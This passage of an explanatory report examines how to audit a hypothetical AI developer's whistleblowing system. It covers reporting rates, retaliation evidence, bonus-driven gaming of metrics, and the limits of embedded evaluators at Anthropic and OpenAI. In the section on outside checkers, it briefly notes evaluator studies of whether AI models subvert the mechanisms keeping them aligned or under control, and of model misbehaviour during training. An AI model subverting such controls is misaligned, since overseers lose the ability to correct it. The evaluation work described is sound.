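| With the six timed until the other department finished | 31 days |
| With the five open cases included as well | 38 days |

If the same checks left year one's figure at 25 days, Cedar became slower, which would overturn the summary's claim that it became faster. The slowdown wouldn't prove that anyone was afraid, because an overworked compliance team could produce the same pattern.

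None of these records covers people who stayed silent, so Cedar also needs an anonymous staff survey.

### The finding

Before seeing those records, an auditor who had only the headline figures, the departures and the press stories could write:

The figures do not show that the speak-up system improved in year two. It is very likely that the company logged fewer reports per employee and that neither growth nor chance explains the whole fall. Some AI safety concerns are probably bypassing the system, since as many appeared first in the press as in the log. The evidence that reporters suffered retaliation is weak, because 5 departures among 20 people could be chance and nobody has established why they left. The higher substantiation rate and the absence of retaliation complaints are too weak to support a conclusion either way.

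The finding leaves open whether anyone did anything wrong, and new evidence could change each part of it separately. If launch-review notes contained fifteen concerns with reasoned answers, the auditor should be less confident that concerns are bypassing the system, though the two press stories would still need explaining. If three of the five leavers had lost projects under the same manager soon after reporting, confidence that retaliation occurred should rise to moderate or higher, even with no complaint on file.

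The board should act before it is certain which reading is right. It can have someone independent contact the 15 named reporters who are still at the company, establish what happened before each press story, and commission the survey. This would take a few weeks and may only confirm the innocent reading, but if the worrying one is right, waiting for a third year of data could lead to another release that nobody dares to question.

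### When the board rewards the numbers

An auditor should also ask whether anyone's pay depended on the figures. Suppose Cedar, at the start of year two, promised its head of compliance a bonus if the median time to closure fell below 14 days, and promised managers a bonus if their teams had no retaliation complaints. The head of compliance could earn the bonus by passing cases that looked slow to other departments on the day they arrived. A manager could earn one by persuading an engineer who suspected retaliation to treat the matter as a disagreement about performance. Both could do this without falsifying a record, and might believe they were being efficient.

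A target for the substantiation rate would encourage investigators to close doubtful cases for insufficient information, and a target for reducing the number of AI safety concerns would reward managers for discouraging people from raising them.

Employers have had this problem with workplace injuries. In 2012 the US labour department's safety agency, OSHA, warned that bonuses for teams with no recorded injuries can discourage workers from reporting them. A worker who reports an injury may cost every colleague the bonus, so colleagues as well as managers can put pressure on the worker to stay quiet. A team bonus for having no retaliation complaints could discourage complaints in the same way. OSHA said in 2018 that employers may still offer rewards for injury-free work if they take steps to ensure that workers feel free to report, for example by also rewarding people who identify hazards.

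Waiting times at the Veterans Affairs hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, are a close parallel to closure times. In 2014 the department's inspector general found about 1,700 veterans who were waiting for a primary care appointment but were not on the official waiting list. For a sample of 226 patients, the official data gave an average wait of 24 days, but the inspector general found 115. Waiting times were a factor in managers' awards and pay rises. The official average was misleading for much the same reason as Cedar's 12 days, because it left out part of the wait.

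Gaming often shows up in the data. If many of Cedar's cases close on days 12 and 13 and hardly any close on days 15 to 20, the 14-day bonus is probably influencing when people mark them closed. Reclassifications that cluster in the last weeks of the bonus year are another warning sign. The auditor can also compare the figures that determined a bonus with similar ones that didn't. If closure times halved but reporters waited as long as before for an explanation, the improvement probably isn't real.

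Cedar would do better to keep these measures out of pay. If the board wants to reward good handling, it could have an outside reviewer score a random sample of case files for thoroughness, fairness and the quality of the reply to the reporter. Managers would find that harder to manipulate because they wouldn't know which files the reviewer would choose.

### Who could check from outside

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer but belong to another organisation, seem well placed to check figures like Cedar's. They know enough about the technology to judge whether a concern about a weak test had merit, while an ordinary auditor may not. But the arrangements announced in autumn 2026 are for assessing models, not speak-up systems.

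Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. A company would not normally let its risk assessors open confidential hotline files, so METR's access probably doesn't include those files.

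There is a case for extending it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a pledge in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the role of embedded evaluators as verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments" and reporting incidents, as well as assessing models. Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its safety framework is one of those practices. An evaluator checking whether the company follows its framework could reasonably ask how many staff had said it didn't, and what happened next.

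OpenAI's programme is narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR will examine misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project on whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them aligned or under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on alignment evaluations, with access that Transluce calls "not comparable" to an employee's. None of these descriptions includes speak-up records.

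Some of the assessors will talk to staff, so they may still hear about fear or ignored warnings. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That makes Apollo's team a poor first contact for an engineer who wants to describe retaliation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Without that access, an assessor couldn't check for open debate as Cedar's auditor would. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

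Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. This rule is sensible for a technical claim that someone may have misremembered, but it would work badly for a claim that staff are afraid, because OpenAI would be attesting to a criticism of itself.

Even deep access may leave the public with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others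 to verify. Competition wouldn't justify withholding the number of concerns staff raised, since that total would hardly help a competitor train a better model, though protecting the people who raised them would justify withholding details.

Independence matters more here than in a technical test. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too small, too close to the company and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An engineer who has reported a manager might hesitate to confide in an evaluator who is friends with that manager.

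A better arrangement for Cedar would split the work between an audit firm and embedded evaluators. The audit firm, hired by an independent board committee, could test the log, trace the same-day closures and hold the list of reporters. The evaluators could read a sample of AI safety case files with the names removed and judge whether the answers made technical sense. Transluce's terms are a useful model for reporting the results, since OpenAI can request redactions in the public version but its board's Safety and Security Committee receives the complete one. AIWI recommends regular external audits of speak-up systems and offers companies free help finding auditors.

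The terms for embedded evaluators could still change. EconoTimes reports that by 15 December 2026 Anthropic aims to propose how governments could support these evaluators, including through funding, access and independence. The proposal could include giving evaluators access to anonymised speak-up records and giving any employee a way to contact them without the company knowing.

### What published statistics would reveal

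Outsiders without special access depend on what companies choose to publish. AIWI's examples of companies that publish their whistleblowing policies include Tata Steel, Heineken, the bank ABN Amro and, in technology, ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. AIWI notes that Apple, like OpenAI, publishes its policy but not its results. Microsoft, one of the Future of Life Institute's examples of openness, also publishes annual statistics.

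Annual statistics can be useful even when they leave out what matters most. Suppose Cedar printed its headline figures in its annual report. In a few minutes, an outsider could divide reports by headcount and find that the reporting rate had fallen by 63 per cent, which the board's summary did not mention. If Cedar also gave the numbers behind its percentages, the outsider could see that substantiated reports had fallen from 9 to 6.

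The same outsider couldn't tell whether Cedar had moved its grievances to another system, how many cases were still open, or whether six of the closures were really referrals. The annual report also wouldn't show that a quarter of the named reporters had left. The outsider might notice the two press stories, but wouldn't know whether anyone had raised those problems internally first.

A percentage change without totals is even less informative. Readers can't use the rise in submissions that Boeing published for 2024 to calculate a reporting rate or compare Boeing with another company. The English health service's figures are more useful because they include both the number of cases and the share of people who would speak up again.

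Cedar could let outsiders test most of the worrying reading by adding five things to its annual report:

- reports by channel and by subject, with AI safety concerns shown separately and the counting rule stated
- the numbers behind each percentage, including cases closed without a finding
- the number and age of cases still open, and the number referred elsewhere
- retaliation complaints received, upheld, settled and still open
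- the share of named reporters who left within a year, next to the share for comparable staff

With only 20 named reporters, Cedar should combine several years of data before publishing the last of these, so that nobody can work out who left. AIWI advises employees who are thinking of raising a concern to check whether their company measures and shares how well its reporting system performs. Cedar's staff would be among the most careful readers of these figures, and some would know which cases were missing.
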